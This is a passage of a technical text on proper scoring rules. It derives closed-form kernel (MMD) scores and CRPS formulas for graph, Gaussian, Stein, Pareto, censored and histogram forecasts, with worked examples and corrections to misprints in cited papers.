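An unbiased estimate from random draws is correct on average over repeated sampling, but it is not exact. In the example, the usual estimate of the score has a standard deviation of 0.097 with ten draws from N(0,1) and 0.009 with 1,000 draws. The estimate can be negative, although the score never is. Matching the accuracy of the 33-point sum would take about 5 × 10²¹ draws.

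### Finitely many outcomes

If there are only N possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities p, the kernel is an N × N matrix K, and both expectations are sums. Let e_i be the list with a 1 for the outcome i that occurred and 0 elsewhere. Then

S_k(p,i) = (p − e_i)ᵀ K (p − e_i).

When K is the identity matrix, the score is the Brier score for N categories. Strict propriety is also easier to check for categories than for continuous outcomes. The score is strictly proper exactly when the quadratic form is positive for every nonzero vector of weights that sums to zero, and a computer can check this from the eigenvalues of a matrix.

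*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) applies this to forecasts of a single node in a network, such as the person who started an epidemic. The usual measures are the rank of the true node and the number of steps between it and the forecaster's top choice. The rank does not depend on the network's structure, and counting steps is improper. In the paper's *Resistance score*, h(j,j') is the electrical resistance between nodes j and j' when every link is a one-ohm resistor. The matrix K is then the pseudoinverse of the graph Laplacian, the matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair.

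Suppose five nodes form a chain of 1-ohm links and the source is node 1. One forecaster gives probability ½ each to nodes 1 and 2, and another gives ½ each to nodes 1 and 5. The Brier score is 0.5 for both. The Resistance score is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second, because the resistance is 1 ohm between nodes 1 and 2 and 4 ohms between nodes 1 and 5. If a new link joins nodes 5 and 1, current can flow both ways round the ring, and the resistance between any two neighbours is 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 ohms. Both forecasters then have a Resistance score of 0.2.

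On a chain, the Resistance score equals the ranked probability score, the discrete version of the CRPS. If every node is linked to every other, it is proportional to the Brier score. Unlike resistance, the number of steps between nodes does not give a proper score on every network. Suppose two hubs are each linked to the same three outer nodes, with no other links. The two hubs are then two steps apart, as are any two outer nodes. A forecaster who believes that the source is one of the outer nodes, with equal probabilities, expects a score of 4/3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.67 from reporting that belief. Naming the two hubs with probability ½ each gives a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 1 − ½ = 0.5.

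On large, dense networks, the resistance between two nodes depends almost entirely on how many links each of them has. Hilfiker and colleagues point out that the contribution from these link counts cancels in the score, because the entries of p − e_i add up to zero. They leave open whether the remainder still reflects the shape of the whole network. Their second proposal, the *Diffusion score*, uses the kernel exp(−τL/2), where L is the Laplacian and the evaluator picks the diffusion time τ. At τ = 0 it is the Brier score. In the limit of large τ, it becomes a weighted Brier score for forecasting which connected part of the network contains the source, and it is no longer strictly proper.

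### Kernels that need only moments

A polynomial kernel turns the integrals into moments. If k(x,x') = Σ c_n xⁿ x'ⁿ, then

K_P(y) = Σ c_n yⁿ E(Xⁿ) and K_PP = Σ c_n (E Xⁿ)².

With a polynomial kernel, a forecast with known moments can be scored exactly, even if its density has no closed form. This includes the quadratic kernel on vectors, whose divergence Sriperumbudur and colleagues give in terms of means and covariances.

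Raising the degree of a polynomial kernel brings in more moments, but it never makes the score strictly proper. For example, a forecast with probability 1/6 on each of −√3 and √3 and 2/3 on 0 has the same first five moments as N(0,1), so the kernel (1 + xx')⁵ gives both forecasts the same score at every outcome.

An infinite series can include all the moments, but the sums may diverge. For the kernel exp(xx') and the forecast N(0,σ²), summing the series gives K_PP = 1/√(1 − σ⁴) when σ < 1. When σ ≥ 1, K_PP is infinite and the score does not exist.

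### A Gaussian kernel and a Gaussian forecast

The most useful closed form comes from completing the square. Let the forecast be N(μ,σ²). The embedding at y is

K_P(y) = (1/√(2πσ²)) ∫ exp(−(x − y)²/(2l²) − (x − μ)²/(2σ²)) dx.

Collect the terms in x:

(x − y)²/l² + (x − μ)²/σ² = (x − c)²/v + (y − μ)²/(l² + σ²),

where v = l²σ²/(l² + σ²) and c is a weighted average of y and μ. The second term on the right does not contain x, so it comes out of the integral. What remains is a normal curve with variance v, whose integral is √(2πv). Hence

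K_P(y) = √(l²/(l² + σ²)) exp(−(y − μ)²/(2(l² + σ²))).

For K_PP, note that the kernel depends only on X − X', which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2σ². Setting y = μ in the formula and replacing σ² by 2σ² gives

K_PP = √(l²/(l² + 2σ²)).

With μ = 0, σ = l = 1 and y = 0, K_P(0) is 1/√2 and K_PP is 1/√3, so the score is 0.577 − 1.414 + 1 = 0.163, as above.

The same steps work for vectors. Let L now be the matrix of squared bandwidths, usually diagonal, and Σ the covariance matrix of the forecast. Then

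K_P(y) = √(det L / det(L + Σ)) exp(−½ (y − μ)ᵀ (L + Σ)⁻¹ (y − μ)),

K_PP = √(det L / det(L + 2Σ)).

The integral over 2d variables reduces to a determinant, which takes about d³/3 multiplications to compute. If L and Σ are both diagonal, the determinants are products of diagonal entries, and the number of multiplications is proportional to d.

Rustamov (2019), in *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, derives the closed form for comparing a distribution with a standard normal in many dimensions. The paper uses the MMD as a training penalty to push a network's internal codes towards a normal distribution. In its experiments, the exact version worked better than the common approximation by random draws.

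Exact scores also save time in training. Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, work with diffusion models, which generate an outcome by removing noise in many steps. Their network predicts a whole distribution for the noise at each step, either a Gaussian or an average of several Gaussians, and closed-form kernel scores serve as the training loss. An earlier method estimated the loss from several random draws per step, which reportedly made training 1.3 to 7 times slower than for a standard diffusion model. (Their Gaussian kernel score is half the MMD score, and their γ² is 2l².)

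The formula even survives in infinitely many dimensions. Wynne and Nagy (2021), in *Statistical Depth Meets Machine Learning*, give K_P for a Gaussian distribution over whole curves, with det(I + Σ) replaced by the infinite product of 1 + λ_j over the eigenvalues λ_j of the covariance. Suppose the forecast for a curve on [0,1] is Brownian motion, a random path that starts at 0 and moves by independent normal steps, and let the squared distance between two curves be the integral of their squared difference. With bandwidth 1, the eigenvalues are 1/((j − ½)²π²), and the product is cosh(1). For K_PP every eigenvalue doubles and the product is cosh(√2). If the observed curve is flat at zero, the score is

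1/√cosh(√2) − 2/√cosh(1) + 1 = 0.678 − 1.610 + 1 = 0.068.

### Products and changes of variable

Known closed forms can be combined to get others. If the coordinates of a forecast are independent and the kernel is a product of one kernel per coordinate, K_P and K_PP are also products with one factor per coordinate. The coordinates' distributions can come from different families, such as a uniform for one and a normal for another. The Gaussian kernel with diagonal L is such a product. The Laplace kernel exp(−r/l) is one when r is the sum of the coordinates' absolute differences, but not when r is the Euclidean distance. If the kernel is a sum of kernels, the score is the sum of the separate scores. Mixture forecasts also lead to sums, which a later section covers.

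A change of variable gives exact scores for forecasts that are transformations of simple ones. Suppose rainfall on a wet day has a log-normal forecast, meaning that its logarithm is normal. With the kernel k(log x, log x'), the score of this forecast at y equals the score of the normal forecast at log y with the kernel k. If the median is 10 mm, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5 and the bandwidth is 1, outcomes of 5 mm and 20 mm both score 0.340. This score measures distance by the ratio of rainfall amounts, which may not be what the evaluator wants.

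The transformation must be the same for all forecasts. Briol, Gessner and colleagues (2025), in *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings*, suggest using the cumulative distribution function F of P itself, which turns P into a uniform distribution on [0,1], so that closed forms for the uniform distribution suffice. (They print the transformation where its inverse belongs.) This works for their main purpose, numerical integration against one given distribution, but not for scoring, because the kernel then depends on the forecast. That breaks propriety in the same way as a bandwidth computed from the forecaster's own sample. For example, with the CRPS on the transformed scale, any continuous forecast scores u² − u + 1/3, where u = F(y). An honest forecaster has a uniformly distributed u and an average score of 1/6. A forecaster who issues a far too wide distribution centred on the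 likely outcomes always has u close to ½ and gets a better score, about 1/12.

### The dictionary of known embeddings

Briol and colleagues collected the known closed forms for K_P and K_PP, which had been scattered across several fields, and implemented them in a tested Python library. The table lists their main pairs of kernel and distribution.

| Kernel | Forecast | K_P | K_PP |
|---|---|---|---|
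| Gaussian | uniform on a box | known | known |
| Gaussian | normal, any covariance | known | known |
| Matérn, orders ½, 3/2, 5/2 and so on | uniform on an interval | known | known |
| Matérn, orders ½, 3/2 and 5/2 | normal, one dimension | known | marked "?" |
| Wendland, order 0 | uniform on an interval | known | known |
| Wendland, orders 0 and 2 | normal, one dimension | known | marked "?" |
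| Fractional Brownian motion | uniform on an interval | known | known |
| Power series | uniform on a box, or normal with independent coordinates | known | known |
| Sobolev kernels on a sphere or circle | uniform on the whole sphere or circle | constant | constant |
| Stein | any with a computable gradient of the log density | 0 | 0 |

The order of a *Matérn* kernel sets its smoothness. Order ½ gives the Laplace kernel, and the kernel approaches the Gaussian as the order grows. *Wendland* kernels are exactly zero beyond a distance l, so most pairs of distant points need no computation. The simplest, of order 0, is 1 − r/l for points a distance r ≤ l apart. The fractional Brownian motion kernel is the energy kernel in one dimension, with the distance raised to a power between 0 and 2.

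A pair that suits numerical integration may be of little use for scoring. An integration problem has one distribution P, but an evaluator must handle every forecast that someone might issue. The rows for spheres and circles cover only the forecast that treats all directions as equally likely. An evaluator can use that forecast as a baseline for wind direction, but cannot use those rows to score a forecast that favors wind from the west.

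The entries for uniform forecasts are easy to check, because the difference of two independent uniform draws from an interval of width r has a triangular density. For a kernel κ(x − x') this gives

K_PP = (2/r²) ∫₀ʳ (r − t) κ(t) dt.

For the Wendland kernel of order 0, the result is 1 − r/(3l) if r is at most l, and l(3r − l)/(3r²) if r is larger. Briol and colleagues print the first expression with the condition r > l, which should be r < l.

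### Doubling the variance fills the gaps

The question marks in the table concern the most common forecast of all, the normal distribution, so they matter. Briol and colleagues write of the Wendland kernels that they neither found the missing integrals nor managed to compute them. Integrating K_P against the normal density a second time does look hard, since K_P already contains products of exponentials and error functions. But the argument used for the Gaussian kernel works for any translation-invariant kernel. If X and X' are independent draws from N(μ,σ²), then X − X' has the same distribution as Z − μ, where Z is a draw from N(μ,2σ²). So

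K_PP for variance σ² = K_P(μ) for variance 2σ².

Whenever K_P has a closed form for normal forecasts of every variance, K_PP has one too, with no further integration. For the Laplace kernel, the dictionary's formula at y = μ reduces to

K_P(μ) = exp(σ²/(2l²)) erfc(σ/(l√2)),

where erfc is the complementary error function. Doubling the variance gives

K_PP = exp(σ²/l²) erfc(σ/l).

With σ = l = 1, this is e × erfc(1) = 0.428. The frequency formula gives the same value without the shortcut. The squared characteristic function of N(0,1) is exp(−u²), the Laplace weight is 1/(π(1 + u²)), and their product integrates to e × erfc(1).

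The next table applies the same rule to all five missing entries, with R(z) = exp(z²) erfc(z) and w = l/(2σ). The last two columns use σ = l = 1, and the score is for an outcome equal to the forecast mean.

| Kernel | K_PP for the forecast N(μ,σ²) | K_PP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn ½ (Laplace) | R(z), with z = σ/l | 0.428 | 0.381 |
| Matérn 3/2 | (1 − 2z²) R(z) + 2z/√π, with z = √3 σ/l | 0.518 | 0.246 |
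| Matérn 5/2 | (1 − 4z²/3 + 4z⁴/3) R(z) + (1 − 2z²/3) 2z/√π, with z = √5 σ/l | 0.540 | 0.214 |
| Wendland 0 | erf(w) − (1 − exp(−w²))/(w√π) | 0.271 | 0.533 |
| Wendland 2 | (1 − 3/w² − 9/(4w⁴)) erf(w) + 8/(w³√π) + (1 − 7/(2w²)) exp(−w²)/(w√π) | 0.220 | 0.611 |

As the order of the Matérn kernel rises, K_PP approaches the Gaussian kernel's 0.577, as it should.

A closed form can still be inaccurate when computed. In the formula for R(z), exp(z²) overflows double precision once z exceeds about 27, although R(z) itself is small. Numerical libraries avoid this by providing R(z) as a single function, often called erfcx. Cancellation in the Wendland formula of order 2 is a worse problem. If the forecast's standard deviation is 100 bandwidths, terms as large as 36 million cancel to leave 0.0023, and about ten of the sixteen available digits are lost. Integrating the kernel numerically against the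 density of X − X' is then more accurate than the formula.

The shortcut depends on the normal distribution keeping its shape when one subtracts two independent draws. A few other distributions share this property. The difference of two draws from a Cauchy distribution with scale γ is again Cauchy, with scale 2γ. For a Gaussian kernel this gives

K_PP = exp(2γ²/l²) erfc(√2 γ/l),

which is 0.336 for γ = l = 1, and K_P(y) is a multiple of the Voigt function, a standard curve in spectroscopy that numerical libraries provide. So a forecast without a finite mean can have an exact MMD score. Student's t distributions with more than one degree of freedom do not keep their shape, and neither do most skewed distributions. For these, K_PP is usually a matter of numerical integration. The shortcut also fails for kernels that depend on more than x − x', such as the polynomial ones.

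### Many dimensions, one integral

In several dimensions, closed forms are rare unless the kernel is Gaussian. For a large class of other kernels, however, normal forecasts need only one integral. Wynne and Nagy use an old theorem showing that certain kernels that depend only on the distance between x and x' are averages of Gaussian kernels over different bandwidths. They state it for function spaces, but it also covers ordinary vectors if the same function of distance gives a positive definite kernel in every dimension, as it does for the Matérn kernels. Wendland kernels lose positive definiteness in high dimensions, so the theorem does not cover them.

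The *inverse multiquadric* kernel 1/√(1 + r²/l²) shows how this helps. It equals the average of exp(−T²r²/(2l²)) when T is a standard normal number. For each fixed T this is a Gaussian kernel with a known K_PP, so

K_PP = E Πⱼ (1 + 2T²λⱼ/l²)^(−1/2),

where λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of the forecast's covariance matrix and the expectation is over T alone. K_P(y) follows in the same way. For a standard normal forecast with 100 coordinates, an integral over 200 variables becomes an integral over one.

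With l = 1, the inverse multiquadric kernel gives K_PP = 0.071. The Gaussian kernel with the same bandwidth gives K_PP = 3^(−50), or about 10⁻²⁴, and hardly distinguishes between forecasts. The inverse multiquadric decays slowly enough to remain informative even when its bandwidth is not adapted to the dimension.

### Densities with an unknown constant

Some models, including many Bayesian posterior distributions and neural energy models, specify a density p only up to a constant factor. The forecaster can compute a function f with p = f/Z, but not Z, the integral of f over all outcomes. None of the formulas so far work for these models, and neither does the logarithmic score, because it requires log Z.

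*Stein kernels* seem to offer a way out. They build on the gradient of the log density, s(x) = d/dx log p(x), which does not change if one replaces p by f, since log Z is a constant. Start from any smooth kernel k and define

k_P(x,x') = s(x)s(x')k + s(x) ∂k/∂x' + s(x') ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x'.

A short calculation shows that this equals

k_P(x,x') = (1/(p(x)p(x'))) ∂²/∂x∂x' [p(x) k(x,x') p(x')].

Multiplying by p(x') and integrating over x' gives the embedding of P. The factor p(x') cancels, which leaves the integral of a derivative. That integral is the difference between the values of p(x) k(x,x') p(x') at x' = ∞ and x' = −∞, and both values are zero if k is bounded and the density vanishes at infinity. So K_P(x) = 0 for every x, and K_PP = 0, for any such density.

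Putting this into the score formula leaves only k_P(y,y), and that is not a proper score. With a Gaussian base kernel and the forecast N(μ,σ²),

k_P(y,y) = (y − μ)²/σ⁴ + 1/l².

Suppose l = 1 and the forecaster believes the outcome follows N(0,1). Reporting N(0,1) has an expected score of 2, while reporting N(0,2²) gives 1.06, and still wider forecasts do even better. This happens because the only remaining term depends on the forecast, unlike the k(y,y) of an ordinary kernel score. If the evaluator instead builds the Stein kernel from one fixed distribution, such as the long-run climate, the score is proper again, but K_P is zero only for a forecast equal to that distribution, so any other forecast requires the integrals.

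Stein kernels can be used soundly, but only with several outcomes from the same distribution. In *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026) give conditions under which the *kernel Stein discrepancy* between P and the true distribution Q is the MMD computed with k_P. Since K_P and K_PP vanish, its square is E k_P(Y,Y') for two independent outcomes Y and Y' from Q. In *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016) estimate this square by averaging k_P over all pairs of different outcomes, to test whether a sample could have come from a given model.

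If outcomes follow N(0,1), the squared discrepancy is 0 for the forecast N(0,1) and 0.108 for N(0,2²), so the two forecasts are now ranked correctly. This depends on averaging only over pairs of different outcomes. If the average also includes each outcome paired with itself, N(0,2²) scores better on average with nine outcomes or fewer. A weather service that issues a new distribution every day and sees one outcome from each has no pairs of different outcomes to average.

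Proper scores for single outcomes do exist for such densities, but they are not kernel scores. The best known is the *Hyvärinen score*, ½ s(y)² + s'(y) in one dimension. Fitting a model with it is called score matching. For the forecast N(0,σ²) the score is y²/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ². If the truth is N(0,1), its expected value is −0.50 for the correct forecast and −0.22 for N(0,2²), an excess of 0.28. With the two distributions swapped the excess is 1.13, so the divergence is not symmetric. *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* (Nagai and Yano, 2026) constructs a class of such scores. It applies a linear operation, such as taking the derivative, to the density and divides the result by the density, so that Z normally cancels, and then combines the ratio with a concave function. Choosing the derivative and the function −u²/2 gives the Hyvärinen score, and other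 choices give well-known fitting methods for discrete data.

The Hyvärinen score doesn't require Z, but it is almost insensitive to how probability is divided between well-separated peaks. Suppose a density has two narrow peaks far apart, one holding 90% of the probability and the other 10%. Near each peak, the share of probability is a constant factor, which disappears from s just as Z does, so swapping the two shares leaves the Hyvärinen score almost unchanged at every likely outcome. The CRPS and the MMD score change substantially after the swap, but to use them the evaluator must either compute Z numerically, which is feasible in one or two dimensions, or draw a sample from the model and score that.

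## For which forecasts does the CRPS have a closed form?

The CRPS scores forecasts of single numbers, so we can always compute it by numerical integration over one variable. A closed form is faster and gives exact gradients, which helps when fitting a model to millions of forecasts. More than a dozen common families of distributions have a closed form, and each formula comes from the same two terms, E|X − y| and ½ E|X − X'|.

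### The normal distribution

Let the forecast be N(μ,σ²), and write Z = (X − μ)/σ and z = (y − μ)/σ. Then |X − y| = σ|Z − z|, so it is enough to work with the standard normal distribution. Let φ be its density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. Since φ'(t) = −tφ(t),

∫_{−∞}^z t φ(t) dt = −φ(z) and ∫_z^∞ t φ(t) dt = φ(z).

Split the observation term at z:

E|Z − z| = ∫_{−∞}^z (z − t) φ(t) dt + ∫_z^∞ (t − z) φ(t) dt

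= [zΦ(z) + φ(z)] + [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

= z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z).

For the self term, Z − Z' is normal with variance 2, so it is √2 times a standard normal variable. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is the result above at z = 0, which is 2φ(0) = √(2/π). Hence ½ E|Z − Z'| = 1/√π, and

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

For N(0,1) and y = 0, the CRPS is 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234. For the temperature forecast N(14, 2²) and a reading of 17 °C, z is 1.5 and the CRPS is 1.99 °C, as in the table in the first section.

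Kneissl and colleagues print the formula without the factor 2 before Φ. The error has no effect at z = 0, because the affected term is multiplied by z, but at 17 °C the misprinted formula gives −0.81, and the CRPS cannot be negative. A reader who copies the formula should therefore test it at a value other than z = 0. Differences in notation can also cause errors. *Deep Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2020) reaches the correct result by integrating the squared distribution function, but there Φ stands for the error function, which equals 2Φ(z√2) − 1 in the notation used here.

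### Two quantities for each family

The same split works for any forecast with a finite mean. Let F be its distribution function, M its mean and M(y) = E[X 1{X ≤ y}] its *partial mean*, the part of the mean that comes from outcomes up to y. Then

E|X − y| = y(2F(y) − 1) + M − 2M(y).

With T for the self term ½ E|X − X'|, the score is

CRPS = y(2F(y) − 1) + M − 2M(y) − T.

So the CRPS has a closed form for a family of forecasts if F, M(y) and T all have one. For positive quantities, economists use M(y) and T, divided by M, to study inequality. If the quantity is income, M(y)/M is the share of total income that goes to people earning at most y, which is the value of the Lorenz curve at F(y), and T/M is the Gini coefficient.

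For example, the gamma density with shape α and rate β satisfies x f_α(x) = (α/β) f_{α+1}(x), so the partial mean is M times the distribution function of a gamma distribution with shape α + 1 and the same rate. For a shape of 2, a scale (1/β) of 1.5 and an outcome of 3, F(3) = 0.594, M = 3, M(3) = 3 × 0.323 = 0.970 and T = 1.125, so the CRPS is 0.564 + 3 − 1.940 − 1.125 = 0.499.

The table rearranges the formulas that Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017) collected for their R package in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*. B is the beta function, Γ(a) the gamma function and Γ(a,x) the upper incomplete gamma function. Rows that name no location or scale use location 0 and scale 1. For location c and scale s, the score is s times the row's formula evaluated at (y − c)/s.

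| Forecast and condition | Mean M | Partial mean M(y) | Self term T | Special functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | −φ(y) | 1/√π | error function |
| Logistic | 0 | yF(y) − log(1 + exp(y)) | 1 | none |
| Laplace | 0 | −½(1 + r) exp(−r), where r is the absolute value of y | 3/4 | none |
| Student's t, ν > 1 degrees of freedom | 0 | −f(y)(ν + y²)/(ν − 1), with f the density | 2√ν B(½, ν − ½) / ((ν − 1) B(½, ν/2)²) | incomplete beta, beta |
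| Gamma, shape α, rate β | α/β | M F_{α+1}(y) | 1/(β B(½, α)) | incomplete gamma, beta |
| Beta on [0,1], shapes a and b | a/(a + b) | M F_{a+1,b}(y) | 2M B(2a,2b)/(a B(a,b)²) | incomplete beta, beta |
| Log-normal, parameters μ and σ | exp(μ + σ²/2) | M Φ((log y − μ)/σ − σ) | M(2Φ(σ/√2) − 1) | error function |
| Generalised extreme value, shape ξ < 1, ξ ≠ 0 | (Γ(1 − ξ) − 1)/ξ | (Γ(1 − ξ, −log F(y)) − F(y))/ξ | (2^ξ − 1) Γ(1 − ξ)/ξ | incomplete gamma |
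| The same with ξ = 0 (Gumbel) | 0.577 | yF(y) + Ei(log F(y)) | log 2 | exponential integral Ei |
| Generalised Pareto, shape ξ < 1 | 1/(1 − ξ) | M(1 − G(y)^(1−ξ)) − yG(y), with G = 1 − F | M/(2 − ξ) | none |
| Poisson, mean λ | λ | λF(y − 1) | λ exp(−2λ)(I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)) | Bessel functions I₀, I₁ |
| Negative binomial, size n, probability p | n(1 − p)/p | M F_{n+1,p}(y − 1) | (M/p) ₂F₁(n + 1, ½; 2; −4(1 − p)/p²) | hypergeometric ₂F₁ |

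For positive families, M(y) and F(y) are zero when y is below the smallest possible outcome. Most of the formulas come from forecasters who needed them, many in weather forecasting. Gneiting and colleagues published the formula for the normal distribution in 2005, Wei and Held those for the two count distributions in 2014, Baran and Lerch the one for the log-normal in 2015, and Taillardat and colleagues those for the beta and log-logistic in 2016. Jordan and colleagues also list a formula for mixtures of normal distributions, and a later section derives it.

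The self term is often the harder of the two quantities to compute, but some families have a shortcut. Since |X − X'| is the larger draw minus the smaller one, T equals the mean of the larger draw minus M, and also M minus the mean of the smaller draw. The larger of two independent draws from a generalised extreme value distribution has a distribution in the same family, as does the smaller of two independent draws from a generalised Pareto distribution. The logistic distribution has a different shortcut. Its density is F(1 − F), so F² equals F minus the density, and integrating F² only requires integrating F.

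For count forecasts, the integral over thresholds is a sum over whole numbers, which makes the formulas easy to check. For a Poisson forecast with mean 1 and the outcome 0, the sum of (1 − F(u))² over u = 0, 1, 2, … is 0.400 + 0.070 + 0.006 + … ≈ 0.476, which matches the Bessel formula. Computing that formula factor by factor fails in double precision once the mean λ exceeds about 357, because the Bessel functions overflow. Libraries avoid this by providing Bessel functions already multiplied by the exponential factor e^(−2λ).

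### The generalised Pareto distribution in full

Hydrologists and insurers use the *generalised Pareto distribution* for the amount by which a quantity exceeds a high threshold. With scale σ and shape ξ, the probability of an excess larger than u is

G(u) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

A larger ξ means a heavier tail, and ξ = 0 gives the exponential distribution as a limit. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) derives the CRPS from the quantile function. Working with the tail G is shorter. For any forecast of a quantity that cannot be negative, and any outcome y ≥ 0, the threshold form of the CRPS is

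CRPS = ∫₀^y (1 − G(u))² du + ∫_y^∞ G(u)² du = y − 2 ∫₀^y G(u) du + ∫₀^∞ G(u)² du.

Both integrals are integrals of powers:

∫₀^y G(u) du = (σ/(1 − ξ)) (1 − G(y)^(1−ξ)),

∫₀^∞ G(u)² du = ∫₀^∞ (1 + ξu/σ)^(−2/ξ) du = σ/(2 − ξ).

Therefore

CRPS = y − (2σ/(1 − ξ)) (1 − G(y)^(1−ξ)) + σ/(2 − ξ).

With σ = 1 and ξ = 0.4, an excess of 1 gives G(1) = 1.4^(−2.5) = 0.431 and a CRPS of 1 − 3.333 × 0.396 + 0.625 = 0.304.

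### Why the mean has to be finite

The long-run average CRPS of an honest forecast is its self term. For the generalised Pareto distribution this is σ/((2 − ξ)(1 − ξ)), as *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) also finds. With σ = 1 it is 0.5 at ξ = 0, 1.04 at ξ = 0.4, 9.1 at ξ = 0.9 and 99 at ξ = 0.99. Both the distribution's mean and the average score grow without limit as ξ approaches 1, but the score of a typical outcome changes far less. At ξ = 0.9 the median outcome scores 0.53, and rare, huge outcomes produce nearly all of the average.

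The Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with one degree of freedom, has no finite mean. The formula for t then divides by zero. The threshold integral stays finite, as an earlier section showed, and it even has a closed form. Differentiating it with respect to y gives

F(y)² − (1 − F(y))² = 2F(y) − 1,

which for the standard Cauchy distribution is (2/π) arctan y. At y = 0 the integral is 2 log 2/π, so

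CRPS = (2/π) [y arctan y − ½ log(1 + y²) + log 2].

The CRPS of a standard Cauchy forecast is finite for each outcome, for example 0.44 for an outcome of 0 and 8.34 for an outcome of 10. But if outcomes follow the Cauchy distribution, the expected score is infinite for every forecast, including the correct one, so no forecast is better than any other in expectation. This is why Waghmare and Ziegel state strict propriety for distributions with a finite mean. In a real evaluation, the average score would keep rising as outcomes accumulate, roughly like the logarithm of their number.

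Subtracting |y| from every score solves this problem. Since |y| does not depend on the forecast, subtracting it changes no comparison between forecasts, and the resulting score has a finite expected value for Cauchy forecasts and outcomes. If the true scale is 1, forecasting a scale of 2 then gives an expected score 0.108 higher than forecasting the true scale. The same subtraction works for generalised Pareto forecasts with ξ between 1 and 2, for which the formula above still gives the threshold integral.

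A formula can also lose accuracy when the forecast's mean is finite but the forecast is close to the boundary where it stops being finite. For Student's t with ν = 1.000001 and the outcome 0, the formula subtracts one term of about 640,000 from another to get 0.44, which loses six digits of accuracy.

### Rain and wind

Rain and wind speed cannot be negative, but normal and logistic distributions extend below zero. *Censoring* fixes this by moving all the probability below zero to the value zero, which suits rain because many days are dry. *Truncation* instead removes that probability and scales up the rest, which suits wind speed because it is hardly ever exactly zero.

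The formula for non-negative quantities covers both cases. Let G(u) be the probability that the original distribution gives to outcomes above u, and let c = G(0). For u ≥ 0, censoring leaves G unchanged and truncation divides it by c. Hence, with A(y) = ∫₀^y G(u) du and B = ∫₀^∞ G(u)² du,

censored: CRPS = y − 2A(y) + B,

truncated: CRPS = y − 2A(y)/c + B/c².

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, both integrals follow from

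∫_{−∞}^a Φ(t) dt = aΦ(a) + φ(a),

∫_{−∞}^a Φ(t)² dt = aΦ(a)² + 2Φ(a)φ(a) − Φ(a√2)/√π.

If the original forecast is N(1, 2²), the censored forecast gives a dry day a probability of 31%, while the truncated forecast gives it a probability of zero.

| Outcome | CRPS, censored at 0 | CRPS, truncated at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.594 | 1.242 |
| 3 | 1.136 | 0.688 |

Jordan and colleagues apply censored forecasts to rainfall in Innsbruck. Each of their 4,971 cases, from 2000 to 2013, pairs 11 weather-model forecasts of three-day rainfall, made five to eight days ahead, with the rain that fell. They fitted censored normal, logistic and Student's t distributions to the cases up to November 2004 and scored the forecasts from January 2005 onward. All three had a much better average CRPS than the raw ensemble of 11 runs, and the logistic and t versions were slightly better than the normal one. They modelled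 the square root of rainfall, so the scores measure errors on that scale, which can change rankings, as an earlier section explained.

For wind speed, *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* lists truncated normal, log-normal and truncated generalised extreme value distributions as the usual choices. Jordan and colleagues leave the last out of their catalogue, but its CRPS also has a closed form. The square of a generalised extreme value distribution function is the distribution function of another member of the family, so every integral in the CRPS can be written using incomplete gamma functions.

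The threshold-weighted CRPS with threshold t is the ordinary CRPS after censoring the forecast and the outcome at t. The formula for censored normal forecasts, and any software that implements it, therefore also gives the exact threshold-weighted CRPS of a normal forecast. For an N(0,1) forecast, a threshold of 2 and an outcome of 3, the score is 0.984.

Splitting the integral at a threshold also works for distributions made of different pieces. The *two-piece normal distribution* joins halves of two normal curves with different spreads, and suits forecasts in which a surprise is more likely in one direction. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) gives its CRPS after what it calls a "tedious but straightforward calculation". Jordan and colleagues derive it more simply as the sum of two scores, one for each side of the join.

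A mixture of distributions may have no closed form for the CRPS even when each component has one. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) notes that this is the case for a mixture of a truncated normal and a truncated log-normal distribution. The obstacle is the self term, which also includes the expected distance between draws from different components.

### Histograms and quantile splines

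Forecasters don't need a named family. If F is a straight line on each of several intervals, the gap between F and the step function of the outcome is also a straight line on each interval, once the interval that contains y is cut in two at y. If the gap runs from d₀ to d₁ over an interval of width w, its square integrates to

w (d₀² + d₀d₁ + d₁²)/3,

and the CRPS is the sum of these pieces.

A histogram forecast has this form. For example, a wind gust forecast might give a probability of 0.2 to 0–10 m/s, 0.5 to 10–20 m/s and 0.3 to 20–40 m/s, with the probability spread evenly within each bin. The observed gust is 25 m/s, where F is 0.775.

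| Interval (m/s) | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| 10–20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.233 |
| 20–25 | 0.7 | 0.775 | 2.722 |
| 25–40 | −0.225 | 0 | 0.253 |

The total is 5.34 m/s. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) uses a neural network to predict such bin probabilities and finds that the choice of bins matters a great deal. The network is trained with the categorical logarithmic score, which does not account for the distance between bins. The paper also gives the closed form of the CRPS, which could be used for training instead.

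The alternative is to describe the forecast by its quantile function q(τ), the value that the outcome stays below with probability τ. If a = F(y) is the level at which q passes through the outcome, then

CRPS = y(2a − 1) + 2 ∫_a^1 q(τ) dτ − 2 ∫₀^1 τ q(τ) dτ.

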